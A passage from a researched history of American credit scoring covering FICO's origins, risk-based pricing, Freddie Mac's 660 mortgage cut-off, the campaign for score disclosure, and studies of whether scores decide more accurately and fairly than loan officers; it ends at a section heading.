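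At first Fair Isaac made a separate PreScore card for each client and each bureau, which was expensive for banks that operated nationally. One of its analysts tried to build a single card for all the bureaus but failed, because the bureaus recorded different information in different ways. The company then built one general card per bureau, from samples that the bureaus supplied on magnetic tape, and the bureaus ran the cards on their own computers. Fair Isaac could now charge for each use of a card instead of selling the card. It no longer had to photograph and code paper files for every client, and small lenders that could not have afforded their own scorecard could use the general one.

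Management Decision Systems introduced a general-purpose bureau score in 1987, before its rival Fair Isaac did, according to *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004), a paper by a Fair Isaac vice-president. The Management Decision Systems score mainly predicted bankruptcy. Fair Isaac's 1989 score, which the industry soon called the FICO score, was meant to predict any serious failure to repay.

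The bureaus were reluctant to sell the score. Fair Isaac had spent years showing lenders how to avoid buying credit reports, and the bureaus regarded the company as unfriendly. Fair Isaac turned to its own customers, large lenders such as Citibank and American Express, which then asked the bureaus for the score. When TRW tried to back out of contract negotiations at the last minute, lenders threatened to stop buying from it, and TRW returned to the talks. By 1991 all three bureaus had a version of the score.

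The three versions used different formulas, because the bureaus' records still differed, but Fair Isaac put the results on a common scale. On a scale of this kind, equal steps in the score multiply the odds of repayment by the same amount. For example, analysts might give a score of 600 to anyone with odds of 20 to 1 and add 20 points each time the odds double:

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 20)

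Someone with odds of 40 to 1 would then score 620, and someone with odds of 80 to 1 would score 640, whichever bureau's formula produced the odds. A lender could therefore switch bureaus without changing its cut-off. As Fishelson-Holstine points out, the actual odds at a given score still vary between lenders and over time, so a lender that wanted to know what 640 meant for its own customers had to check.

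### Why lenders stopped asking about telephones

Weinberg holds that lenders moved to repayment records for economic reasons, not for reasons of public policy. The origins of PreScore support this. Fair Isaac developed it after a client suggested a way to sell more cards, and a bank that mailed offers to strangers had no application forms to score.

Cost also kept personal details out of credit scores. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, explains that bureau scores leave out income and occupation because collecting these facts and keeping them reliable would have cost the bureaus too much. Lenders could legally consider both. Early computers had little memory, and Marketplace reports that bureaus kept facts such as how many cards a person had but dropped impressions of how responsible a borrower seemed.

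Fair Isaac also kept selling application scorecards, charging $44,000 for a lender's first one in 1990. The company presumably did not change the inputs to satisfy its critics, or it would have withdrawn the product they were criticising. The continued sales also suggest that Weinberg's change was less complete than it sounds, since a lender could buy a bureau score and still score its own application form.

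Lawmakers may have influenced the change indirectly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act had made neighbours' remarks more troublesome to keep than payment codes. Having to explain refusals had embarrassed lenders that scored postal codes, and "late payments" was a much easier reason to print in a letter. But the former staff whom Poon interviewed about PreScore recalled clients, data and sales, not critics. Although they may have had commercial reasons to remember it that way, Bill Fair's 1979 defence of using any predictive trait also suggests that critics did not drive the change.

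### A score as a record of conduct

Whatever the motive, the new inputs gave the industry a better answer to its critics. Someone whom Amoco had refused because of her postal code could improve her score only by moving, whereas a lender could tell someone with a low bureau score to pay on time and borrow less. Kiviat argues that leaving out income and occupation made it easier to think of scores as measures of people's behavior rather than their social position.

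Poon adds that the common scale made risk look like a property of the person. With custom scorecards, the same applicant could have different odds with each lender. Once the three bureaus used one scale and kept recalculating scores, a difference between their scores looked like an error in measuring something real, and a fall in the score looked like a change in the borrower.

The new description is partly right. People have some control over whether they pay a bill, and a bureau score responds when they start paying on time. They have less control over the age of their accounts, which they can increase only by waiting, and often very little over the events that cause late payments.

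The score leaves out income and wealth, but both still affect it because they affect whether people can make their payments. Suppose two workers each lose $1,000 in wages through illness. One has $3,000 in savings and pays her card bill as usual. The other has no savings and misses a payment. Their files now record different conduct, mainly because only one had savings. The law review article *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* observes that inequality in lending persists even when computers consider only past borrowing behaviour, and later studies found racial gaps in scores.

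Fair Isaac's general counsel, McCorkell, acknowledged the problem in a 1996 article for American Banker, a trade newspaper. He wrote that a recession, layoff or serious illness could easily make "the best-intentioned borrower" seriously late. He also asked, fairly, how a lender could measure character before seeing how someone actually paid. A lender can learn more about how people pay from their payment records than from their addresses, but can't learn from those records who was to blame for a late payment.

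The change also weakened critics' position. People who had lost points for their address could object that the lender was judging them by their neighbours, but anyone marked down for late payments first had to explain why they had paid late.

### Charging for risk instead of refusing it

Early scorecards helped lenders decide whom to refuse. In the late 1980s and 1990s lenders also began to use scores to set interest rates, a practice called risk-based pricing, first for credit cards and car loans and then for mortgages.

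Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000. Each loan costs the lender $80 for staff and interest on its own borrowing, so it must collect $108,000 to break even. If 4 borrowers default and repay nothing, the other 96 must each pay back $1,125, an interest rate of 12.5%. In a riskier group where 10 borrowers default, the other 90 must each pay back $1,200, a rate of 20%.

A lender that charges everyone 12.5% would lose $6,750 on the riskier group, so it refuses them. A lender that prices by risk accepts both groups and charges the riskier one 20%. The 90 people in that group who repay in full each pay $75 more than people in the safer group, to cover the losses on the 10 who do not. The higher rate may itself cause more defaults. If two more people default because of it, the lender has to raise the rate to about 22.7%.

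Lenders could also aim to make a profit, not just cover their losses. Kiviat quotes a credit scoring textbook by Anderson in which the ideal customer has a high balance and "misses the odd payment but does not default". Anderson also notes that these customers are often the closest to default.

The share of American households with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998. Scoring contributed to this growth by making it cheaper to screen applicants, but interest rate deregulation also helped. Kiviat says it is difficult to tell how much scoring increased lending overall.

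Risk-based pricing probably reduced protest too, although the evidence is indirect. People who would once have been refused now got the loan, which gave them less reason to complain and perhaps some reason to be grateful. Applicants also know when they have been refused, but someone paying 20% may not know that a colleague is paying 12.5%. Refusal letters that named the applicant's area had led to the 1979 redlining bill. With hundreds of possible prices, few borrowers could tell which rule had harmed them or who else it had harmed.

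This shows at most that people acquiesced, since someone who accepts a loan at 20% because the alternative is no loan has not agreed that the rate is fair.

### Freddie Mac's letter

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae buy home loans from lenders, which can use the money to make new loans. The two companies pool the loans they buy and sell investors shares in the pools. Before the mid-1990s, they controlled loan quality with thick rulebooks. Lenders interpreted the rules differently, so one lender's grade A− loan could look much like another's grade B.

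The credit information was also unreliable. Mortgage brokers ordered reports that combined data from several bureaus, and the firms that prepared these reports would change entries that a mortgage worker said were wrong. This gave brokers, who earned commission on completed loans, what a former Fair Isaac specialist described to Poon as "wiggle room". Fair Isaac had hoped to build a mortgage score from the combined reports, but Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae knew about the changes and would not accept one.

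Both were also developing automated underwriting, in which a computer program assesses a mortgage application. The first programs converted the rule books into software or tried to reproduce the decisions of human underwriters. By the mid-1990s statistical programs were replacing them. A statistical program works in roughly three steps:

1. The lender enters the borrower's income and finances, the type of loan and the value of the property.
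2. The program adds information about the borrower's credit history.
3. A formula based on how past mortgages turned out weighs all of this together and estimates the risk of default.

Freddie Mac made its program, Loan Prospector, available to all its lenders in February 1995. It chose to use the FICO score, which brokers could not alter, rather than feed raw bureau data into the formula. It announced this to the industry in a letter dated 11 July 1995, which also gave a score of 660 as a guide to which loans counted as prime, or good enough for ordinary investors. The decision surprised Fair Isaac, which had wanted to sell a score designed for mortgages.

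Fannie Mae adopted the same line in October. Industry insiders told Poon that Fannie Mae had little choice, because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had turned down.

Freddie Mac supported the line with its own research, which found that borrowers scoring below 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. This doesn't mean that most people with low scores lost their homes. If 1 in 1,000 of the higher group entered foreclosure, for example, 18 in 1,000 of the lower group would.

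Freddie Mac intended 660 as a soft minimum. Someone who scored 640 could still qualify if the rest of the application was strong, for example because of a large down payment. But 660 soon became the usual boundary between prime and subprime lending. Federal manuals for bank examiners later described it as the industry benchmark, though they did not endorse any single cut-off. Lenders could now put borrowers with scores of 655 and 665 in different markets, even though they posed much the same risk.

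Kiviat writes that Freddie Mac established scoring in mortgage lending "overnight", but lenders took longer to follow. In 1998 only half of prime mortgages and 30% of others had a credit score in their data files, according to figures Poon cites from the rating agency Standard & Poor's. By 2003 almost all did.

### Who gained from scoring mortgages

The score gave Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae a consistent measure that they could check without trusting the broker. It also helped Freddie Mac explain its software to Congress. Freddie Mac's 1996 report to a Senate subcommittee equated the FICO score with "creditworthiness", a word legislators already knew, although the score is a statistical estimate that changes from month to month.

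Investors could now compare loans from lenders they had never dealt with. Standard & Poor's used scores to rate pools of mortgages and checked other companies' underwriting programs against its own standards, which pressured those companies to include the FICO score too. Fannie Mae later removed the score from its own formula but still required lenders to submit one with each loan. Poon infers from this that buyers of mortgage securities needed the score even when the underwriting program didn't use it.

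Fair Isaac was paid whenever lenders used its scores, and it grew from an estimated $50 million in 1991 to over $250 million in 1999, largely because of this product. Lenders got faster decisions, and some stopped checking high-scoring applicants as thoroughly. According to Fishelson-Holstine, for example, they accepted tax forms instead of verifying income, and appraisals in which the appraiser only drove past the house.

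Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae generally charged everyone who qualified for a given type of loan the same rate. Other lenders used the same scores to set prices for people who scored below 660. One of them, First Franklin, used the slogan "Score it, price it, close it". Officials had adopted the score to keep risky loans out of their own pools, but these lenders used it to build a separate market for such loans. That market collapsed in the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

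Large lenders had pressed the bureaus to sell the score, and the two main buyers of mortgages then pressed lenders to use it. Borrowers had almost no part in these decisions. This is strong evidence that the interests of lenders and mortgage buyers drove the spread of scoring in these years, whatever the public thought of it.

### The Federal Reserve governor's store card

Around the start of 1996, the press reported that the Bank of New York had refused a Toys "R" Us store card to Lawrence Lindsey, a Federal Reserve governor who was well paid and had no reported late payments. The bank's scoring system counted inquiries, which are requests to see an applicant's credit report, and much of the argument was about whether it should.

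McCorkell replied for Fair Isaac in American Banker. The company's research had found that applicants with seven or eight inquiries were three times as risky as the average applicant and six times as risky as those with none. If 3% of all applicants defaulted, 9% of those with seven or eight inquiries would default and 91% would pay. McCorkell conceded that Lindsey would probably have paid too, but argued that a lender has to ask how many out of 1,000 similar applicants would repay, because nobody can predict what one person will do.

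This was a good defence of the bank's policy, but it also shows a limit to describing a score as a record of conduct. Lindsey had not missed any payments. Someone who applies for credit may be short of money or may be comparing offers. McCorkell said that Fair Isaac's systems ignored inquiries from promotional mailings or lenders' reviews of existing accounts, and counted only those that followed a person's own request. The inquiries therefore did reflect something the person had done, though not necessarily anything unwise.

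McCorkell also suggested that a single mother from a minority group, earning a quarter of Lindsey's salary and with a couple of minor late payments, might be a better risk than Lindsey. A loan officer would have refused her, he wrote, and no newspaper would have covered it. He was right that much of the surprise came from assuming that a man in Lindsey's position must be a safe borrower. But the woman was hypothetical, and he said only that the data "just might" favour her.

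Another objection was that the records could contain mistakes. In American Banker's *Horror at Credit Scoring Is Not Just Foot-Dragging*, a columnist described accepting a free trial of *New York* magazine and then cancelling it as the offer allowed. A collection agency demanded $19.97 anyway and warned that the magazine might go on listing him as delinquent. He feared that such a debt could reach his credit record without his knowing until a lender refused him. Bankers had told him that applications for $50,000 or less were decided by computer without anyone looking at them, and he reported that this horrified many community bankers.

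Fishelson-Holstine writes that developers deal with bad data by leaving out items that are often missing or unreliable. This makes a scorecard more accurate for applicants in general, but it doesn't help someone whose file contains a false debt. That person has to find the mistake and get it corrected under the 1970 Act.

### What the Comptroller told banks in 1997

On 20 May 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued Bulletin 97-24, *Credit Scoring Models*. Much of it warned banks about using scorecards carelessly, but it also gave them some legal reassurance. If a bank based its decisions on scores alone, two applicants with different scores were not "similarly situated", so treating them differently was not what lawyers call disparate treatment.

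Suppose a bank has a cut-off of 200. It refuses a black applicant who scored 195 and accepts a white applicant who scored 205. Under the guidance, the difference in scores is enough to explain the difference in treatment. But if a manager makes an exception for a white applicant who scored 194, an examiner may ask why the black applicant did not get one.

The OCC allowed such overrides but told banks to set clear rules for them and record the reasons, and it said its examiners would look at them particularly. One bank planned to score internet applications with Fair Isaac's system while loan officers went on judging those made by telephone, by mail or in person. The OCC did not object, but warned that the bank would inevitably treat some similar borrowers differently. A bank that wanted to avoid such differences therefore had a reason to score everyone and make few exceptions.

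The reassurance did not cover the effects test, but the OCC said it would not examine a factor further if it was statistically related to repayment and had an "understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. This partly answered Capon's old complaint that nobody could explain the correlations. A record of late payments easily meets this standard, but a postal code or the age of a car might not. The switch to repayment records had made scoring easier to defend in law, but the guidance came too late to have caused the switch.

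The OCC also warned that a bank could lose money even if its scores ranked people correctly. This often happened with mailed offers, because people with weaker scores were more likely to accept. Suppose 2% of one group default and 6% of another, and a bank expects half its new customers to come from each group. It would expect an overall default rate of 4%. If 80% come from the riskier group, the overall rate is 5.2%, even though the bank predicted each group's rate correctly.

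A worse economy could have a similar effect. In the OCC's example, a score of 200 at first means 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later only 30. People with higher scores still repay more often than those with lower scores, but the bank has about twice as many bad accounts as it planned for. The OCC pointed out that banks had so far used scores for small business loans only in prosperous times, and told them to test the models again when business declined.

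## How a secret number became public (1999–2010)

By the late 1990s, most borrowers who had heard of credit scores had heard of them through mortgages. Freddie Mac had adopted the FICO score partly to curb misconduct by mortgage brokers. Poon describes how brokers then told home buyers who were refused loans that the score was to blame. Buyers now knew to ask about the score, but the law let them inspect everything in their credit files except that number.

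On 22 July 1999 the Federal Trade Commission held a public forum on credit scoring in Washington. Peggy Twohig, a Commission official, said the law neither required bureaus and lenders to disclose scores nor stopped them from doing so. But according to the Commission's transcript, *The Consumer and Credit Scoring* (1999), Kirk Willison of Countrywide Home Loans, a large mortgage lender, said his company's contract with Fair Isaac prohibited it from telling applicants their scores. After listening all day, he had decided that Congress was wrong to exclude scores from consumers' right to see their credit files.

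### Why Fair Isaac kept the score from borrowers

McCorkell, Fair Isaac's general counsel, told the forum that he did not mind people getting their scores and reason codes, but he wanted to avoid the conversation that would follow. Someone with a 680 who needed a 685 would ask what to do that afternoon to raise it by the next day. He said Fair Isaac's job was to predict how people would pay, and the company did not want them changing their behaviour just to change the score.

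This worry about gaming has some merit. Suppose 3% of borrowers with a score of 700 default, and 5% of those with a score of 680. If 200 people at 680 reach 700 by moving their debts around, without becoming any safer, 10 of them will default. A lender with 1,000 other borrowers at 700 would then have 40 defaults among 1,200 people, or 3.3% instead of 3%. But someone who raises a score by paying every bill on time for a year may have become a safer borrower. The industry offered no figures on how many people would do each.

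McCorkell also had a technical reason for not giving advice. The FICO score came from several scorecards. The computer first separated files with serious late payments from the rest, then divided them further by the number and age of the accounts and how recently the person had opened new ones. A score of 700 meant the same risk on every scorecard, but the same facts could count differently on each one, and paying off a debt might move someone to another scorecard. He could calculate the effect of one change if everything else in the file stayed the same, but old entries were always ageing and new ones arriving.

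Sensible advice could therefore lower a borrower's score. Suppose a woman owes $1,000 on each of three cards, each with a $3,000 limit, so she is using a third of her available credit. If she moves the whole debt to the card with the lowest interest rate and closes the other two, she will be using all her available credit, and her score may fall although she owes no more than before. Ginny Ferguson of the National Association of Mortgage Brokers complained that the media were telling people to do this without anyone first looking at their files.

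The credit bureaus stressed that there were many different scores. When Twohig asked what would be so terrible about including the score in a credit report, Ray Crescenzo of the bureaus' trade association replied, "what scores?" Large lenders had their own. Twohig said people meant the FICO score, and Crescenzo said he could not address that. Chris Larsen, chief executive of the online lender E-Loan, later answered Crescenzo's question well when he told Congress that E-Loan had ordered over two million credit reports with scores and had never needed to specify which score it wanted.

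In the opinion column *Credit Where Credit's Due*, Black (2000) accused Fair Isaac of protecting a method that competitors could easily copy. The company did have a formula to protect, but telling a borrower that her score is 680 does not reveal how many points each fact about her is worth. Trade secrecy was therefore a much better reason for hiding the scorecards, which assign those points, than for hiding the score.

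### The campaign for disclosure

In February 2000 E-Loan began showing people their FICO scores for free on its website. More than 25,000 people checked their scores in the first four weeks. In April the bureaus cut off the service, under what Larsen called intense pressure from Fair Isaac. E-Loan could still use scores to judge applicants as long as it did not show them to anyone.

California's legislature was by then considering a disclosure bill. In June Fair Isaac published the full list of factors in its score and the relative weight of each category. The company presented this to Congress as its own initiative, but Black thought the bill had frightened it into acting. The National Association of Realtors also attributed the disclosure partly to the bill.

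A House subcommittee took up the question on 21 September. Chris Cannon of Utah had introduced his bill after a constituent asked for help seeing his own score, according to the hearing record, *H.R. 2856—Fair Credit Full Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000). Cannon listed the objections he had heard, including that people would try to "fix" their scores, and replied that this was the purpose of the bill.

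Senator Charles Schumer of New York, who had a similar bill, argued that a market cannot work properly when only the seller knows what the buyer's credit is worth. He said that cutting the rate on a $150,000 mortgage by one and a half percentage points would save a family $1,500 a year. His figure was if anything too low, since a 30-year loan of that size costs about $1,153 a month at 8.5% and $998 at 7%, a difference of roughly $1,860 a year.

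The best evidence for this argument had come from a lender at the 1999 forum. Dusty Lashbrook of mortgage.com said its website let customers assess their own credit, and 40% of those who put themselves in the subprime group qualified for an ordinary loan. His company moved them to the cheaper loan, but he acknowledged that many lenders would have seen a chance for profit. The figure covers one company's online customers, who may not have been typical, but those who underrated their credit stood to gain most from knowing their scores.

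Twohig explained to the subcommittee why the existing law did not protect them. A lender that refused someone had to give its main reasons. A lender that instead offered a loan at a higher price because of the person's score did not have to tell them so if they accepted.

Other witnesses wanted disclosure because it would expose mistakes. Alexander Arader, a Connecticut mortgage broker, said the three bureaus' scores differed by more than 100 points for over 30% of his clients. One client had never paid late but scored 550, which Arader believed was largely because a former college friend had obtained a court judgment over $100 of disputed concert tickets. Edmund Mierzwinski of U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, expected that people who could see their scores would press the bureaus to correct such records.

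By then the industry no longer opposed disclosure outright. Cheryl St. John of Fair Isaac said the company supported it for mortgage applicants, provided they received the score the lender had used, together with the credit report and the reasons. Stuart Pratt, speaking for the bureaus, warned that a law covering every kind of score would reveal to criminals how shops detected bad cheques. He also strongly resisted any rule that would make the bureaus give out Fair Isaac's score instead of their own. When Sue Kelly of New York asked which scores the bills covered, Harold Ford of Tennessee, who had a third bill, said he was embarrassed to admit that the sponsors did not know.

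Mierzwinski said consumer groups had long supported disclosure, but he credited estate agents, mortgage brokers and E-Loan with making it a prominent issue. These businesses earned money when a loan went through, and an applicant who knew her score was easier to help. Jan Barnes, an estate agent from Maryland, described two young teachers at the same school who wanted to buy homes. The lender approved one immediately and turned down the other, and Barnes could not tell him what to improve because she was not supposed to know his score.

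In 1979 senators had asked Bill Fair which facts a lender had any right to consider, but in 2000 no member of the subcommittee asked whether lenders should score people at all. Ford said that scoring had helped end much of the discrimination of a generation earlier, but he complained that borrowers could not see the result.

### What the laws gave borrowers, and at what price

California's law applied to requests made from 1 July 2001. It covered loans on property in the state and applicants with a current Californian mailing address, according to BenefitsPRO's *New Credit Score Disclosure Requirements in Calif* (2001). Anyone could also ask a bureau for a score. The California Civil Code's *California § 1785.15.2* (2000) let the bureau charge "a reasonable fee" and required it to warn the customer that the lender might use a different scoring model.

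The California Code also required home lenders that used a score to give the applicant a copy of the score information as soon as reasonably practicable. But according to *Section 1785.20.2*, LegalFix's reprint of the provision, lenders did not have to explain it. This was strange because Fair Isaac, the mortgage brokers and the Federal Trade Commission had all argued that a score meant little without an explanation, and that the lender was the right one to give it.

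Fair Isaac began selling scores to consumers through a paid website in 2001, a year after its contracts had stopped E-Loan from giving them away. Poon attributes the decision to the California law and the threat of a federal one. The campaign had won people the right to see their scores, and Fair Isaac and the bureaus had gained a new group of customers.

Congress extended the right to the whole country in 2003, but Kiviat points out that people still had to pay to see their scores. Mortgage applicants did not, because the law required home lenders that used a score to disclose it to them. The law also entitled everyone to a free copy of their credit report each year, without the score. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress extended the lenders' duty beyond mortgages with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required any lender that used a score in refusing someone to include it in the refusal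 notice, free of charge. That year regulators also issued a rule under the 2003 law for borrowers who got noticeably worse terms than other customers because of their credit reports. Lenders now generally had to notify these borrowers even if they accepted the loan, which dealt with the gap that Twohig had described ten years earlier.

A borrower who paid for a score in advance could not be sure a lender would use the same one. Kiviat reports that selling people their scores and reports grew into a billion-dollar business, and that the "educational" scores made for this market vary by seller, sometimes enough to move a person from prime to subprime. Mierzwinski had asked Congress in 2000 to require that any substitute score give much the same result as the real one.

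### "How can I improve my score?"

People were asking how to raise their scores before they could see them. Jodie Bernstein, who ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, told the 1999 forum that callers described scoring as a black box and asked how to do better. She thought they sounded like students asking about the SAT, the American college entrance test. The teacher whom Barnes could not help made the same comparison. The new complaint therefore came from the score's power over mortgages. Disclosure let people watch their scores and try to raise them, and the companies selling the scores encouraged this.

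The older complaint persisted. McCorkell told the forum that a good record with a bank counted for more than a good record with a finance company. Margot Saunders, one of the participants, objected that people in poor neighbourhoods often had no bank to go to, and that finance companies charged more, so repaying the same loan to one of them was harder and deserved more credit. The audience applauded. McCorkell said he understood why it felt wrong, but that the data did not support her.

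Seeing the score would not have settled this argument. A borrower marked down for using a finance company could buy her score, read the reason code and find that the entry was accurate. The 1970 Act let her dispute a false record, but not the number of points assigned to a true one. Joe Goldberg of the Pennsylvania attorney general's office told McCorkell that a score was a statement about someone's financial character, made to a third party. He thought anyone who made such a statement had to explain its basis and how a change in behaviour would affect it. Even he was asking only for a better explanation, and did not propose that a borrower should be able to make the lender reconsider.

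Organised businesses had more success in changing the formula. Mortgage brokers and bankers, who were losing business, had objected that people who compared several lenders lost points for each inquiry. The bureaus took the complaint to Fair Isaac, which changed the score in about 1998. Fair Isaac began to count all mortgage inquiries within 14 days as one, did the same for car loans, and ignored any inquiries from the 30 days before it calculated the score. The change also helped borrowers.

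People who pay a website to see their credit scores may already be trying to improve them, so it is hard to tell from those customers whether seeing a score changes what people do. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) avoided this problem in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* by running an experiment in which they chose which student-loan borrowers received the information. Kiviat cites the paper as evidence that people who know their scores start to behave more as lenders would like. That supports what Cannon and Larsen told Congress, though Kiviat does not report the size of the effect. The result also does not show that the borrowers thought their scores were fair.

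### The people with no score

By the mid-2000s the debate had shifted to people who had no score. Some had never borrowed, or had borrowed only from relatives or from small banks that did not report to the bureaus. Others had paid off their debts long before. Kiviat cites research published in 2016 estimating that 26 million Americans had no credit file and another 19 million had files too thin or too old to score. The estimate is now old, and the first figure is less certain than the second because people without files do not appear in the bureaus' records. Researchers have to compare those records with the whole population, and any mistake in matching the two changes the result.

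Scoring companies, lenders, legislators and regulators proposed adding records of rent, electricity, mobile phone and cable television payments to credit files. They often said that people without scores were not getting the credit they deserved. Some members of Congress now wanted the credit bureaus to have more information about people, although Congress had worried in the 1960s that they had too much.

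Kiviat objects that having a score is different from having access to safe and affordable credit. A subprime score can bring offers of the kinds of loans that get people into trouble. The proposal also suited large lenders looking for new customers. It made it hard to ask whether some people would rather not have a file, or why they needed to borrow for ordinary expenses.

The effect on families depended largely on which bills the companies reported. Ford had told the House in 2000 that thousands of people in his Memphis district had to use subprime and predatory lenders because of a missed phone or cable bill. Unpaid bills were thus already reaching the bureaus, but years of paid ones generally were not. If the electric company reported every payment, a family that always paid its bill would gain, but one that fell behind each winter and caught up each spring might go from having no score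 to having a bad one.

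## Whether scores decided better and more fairly than people

The people who wanted more Americans to have a credit score assumed that scores judged borrowers well, as lenders had often promised. After Freddie Mac launched Loan Prospector, its automated mortgage program, in 1995, Senator Carol Moseley-Braun of Illinois asked for written assurance that such programs would be good for borrowers. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), a paper by Freddie Mac staff, says the company promised in reply that statistical models would predict default more accurately than people, leave less room for discrimination and cut costs.

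The promise of lower costs is the easiest to check. Programs assessed applications in minutes instead of days or weeks, and Fannie Mae estimated that this saved up to $1,500 a loan. The promises of accuracy and fairness are harder to test, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Scores against loan officers

Fair Isaac made some of the largest claims for accuracy. Fishelson-Holstine wrote that a typical lender switching from judgment to scoring could cut its losses by 20 to 30% without approving fewer applicants. For example, a lender with 50 defaults among 1,000 borrowers would have 35 to 40 instead. Fishelson-Holstine's paper cites no study for this range.

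The paper does cite a 1997 Fair Isaac study of applicants with low to moderate incomes, which found that scoring would let lenders accept many more of them with no rise in late payments. The paper puts the increase in acceptances at around 60 percentage points but probably means 60%, since it also mislabels a 38% rise in minority home ownership, from 34% to 47%, as 38 percentage points. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how refused applicants would have paid.

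Freddie Mac had better data, from nearly 1,000 mortgages made in 1993 and 1994 that it had bought from a major lender under an affordable housing programme. Human underwriters had already assessed the loans. Freddie Mac's staff ran them through a reconstruction of the 1995 version of Loan Prospector and followed repayments until mid-2001. The table shows how often loans in each group fell 90 days behind, where 1 is the average for the whole sample.

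| Human underwriters | Loan Prospector | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the program and people disagreed about a loan, the program was usually right. The human ratings were almost useless for predicting which loans would fall behind. Overall, the loans people accepted fell behind at 1.03 times the average rate, and those they doubted at 0.96 times.

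This comparison was probably unfair to the underwriters. The sample included only loans that a lender had made, so its staff may already have turned away the obvious bad risks and left only the cases that people find difficult. The loans also came from one lender's programme for lower-income buyers, and Freddie Mac was testing its own product.

The same sample casts some doubt on Freddie Mac's claim that better prediction let each new version of Loan Prospector accept more applicants. The 2000 version would have accepted 87% of these loans, compared with 45% for the 1995 version. But the loans it accepted fell behind at 0.70 times the average rate, up from 0.21 for the 1995 version, so Freddie Mac had also become willing to take more risk. The 2000 version still did better than the human underwriters, who accepted only 52% of the loans, and the loans they accepted had a higher delinquency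 rate.

Freddie Mac later loosened the program again. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing Goals Prompt Freddie Underwriting Changes* (2006) reported that the company was changing it to approve thousands of borderline borrowers to meet its affordable housing goals. Since acceptance rates can rise for reasons like this, a rising rate is poor evidence of accuracy.

### A randomised test on car loans

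The strongest comparison comes from an experiment at one of the ten largest American car lenders, described in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025). The lender introduced an automated system in 2013 but kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to one or the other. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers produced some 140,000 loans. The automated system was a regression equation, much closer to an old scorecard than to modern AI. The human underwriters used the lender's guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers.

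The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 6.8% less often. Jansen and colleagues put the difference in defaults at 1.6 percentage points, which implies that about 22 in 100 of the machine's loans defaulted, compared with 23 or 24 in 100 of the others. The machine's loans also had annual interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the lender's gain came from borrowers paying more interest.

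People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The machine's advantage was greatest on complicated applications, where human judgment might have been expected to help most. It was also large where underwriters had a reason to bend the rules. For risky borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and its underwriters approved a cluster of these borrowers' loans just below that line. Three years later, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'. The underwriters may have recognised the risk and approved the loans anyway to win the business. If so, different incentives might have narrowed the gap.

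The equation depended on the future resembling the past. Khoei studied car loans during the pandemic and found that the performance of automated underwriting fell substantially relative to that of human underwriters, especially on riskier borrowers. A loan officer who reads that restaurants have closed can treat a waiter's application differently the same day, while a model needs new data or someone to adjust it. Wang concludes in *Can Loan Officers Outperform Computers?* that lenders do best when they use both loan officers and models. Based on the evidence from car loans, I would expect an equation to do modestly better than people in ordinary years.

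### What the Federal Reserve found in 2007

Fairness was harder to study because, outside mortgage lending, lenders generally could not record an applicant's race. In 2003 Congress ordered an investigation, which led to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). The Board's staff obtained the anonymized credit files of 301,536 people from TransUnion and their race, sex and age from the Social Security Administration, the first time such records had been combined for a national sample. The staff took scores from June 2003 and checked who fell seriously behind on payments over the next 18 months. They tested two commercial scores, neither of them FICO's, and a model they built themselves.

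To compare the scores, the staff converted each one into a rank from 1 to 100. The table gives the results for one of the commercial scores.

| Group | Average rank | Share in the lowest two tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 54.8 | 12.3% |
| White | 54.0 | 16.3% |
| Hispanic | 38.2 | 30.1% |
| Black | 25.6 | 52.6% |

Age, marital status, estimated income and neighbourhood accounted for about three-quarters of the score gap between white and Hispanic people. Adjusting for the same factors reduced the gap between white and black people by just over half, from 28.3 points to 13.4. The staff had no data on wealth or employment, so they could not tell how much of the remaining gaps those would explain.

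In every group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall behind. But the same score meant slightly different risks for different groups. Scores somewhat understated the risk for black borrowers as a group. Among black people who opened new accounts, 21.7% fell seriously behind, compared with the 18.3% their scores predicted. Recent immigrants had over a quarter fewer bad accounts than predicted on one measure, so scores overstated their risk. Differences in interest rates and other loan terms explained almost none of these gaps.

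The staff also tested whether the facts in a credit file were acting as proxies for race. They recalculated their model's weights using only white people's files. A fact that predicted default only because it helped to tell black borrowers from white ones would have lost its weight in an all-white sample. Neither the weights nor anyone's scores changed much.

The staff did find that the average age of a person's accounts was a partial proxy for the person's age, since people with older accounts tend to be older. When they removed it from the scorecard for people with clean records, the average score rose by 5.4 points for people under 30 and by 6.7 for recent immigrants. But the model also became less accurate, because the age of accounts helped to predict repayment even among people of similar ages.

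The test for racial proxies checks only whether a factor predicts trouble repaying among borrowers of the same race. Missed payments predict trouble among white borrowers too, so they pass the test even if black families miss more payments because they have less in savings.

Lenders welcomed the report. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fed's Credit Score Report Could Allay Lenders' Fears* summarised it as finding that scores "are not discriminatory", which goes further than the evidence. The staff published a version, *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, in an academic journal, which ran it with a commentary by Calvin Bradford on the study's flaws.

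Racial gaps in credit scores persist. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, a 2025 study, finds median scores of 768 for Asian people, 743 for white people, 671 for Hispanic people and 604 for black people. The gaps appear before age 30 and stay much the same through life. They are larger than those in earlier research that relied on postal codes to guess people's race or covered only mortgage applicants.

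### How an accurate score can refuse one group more often

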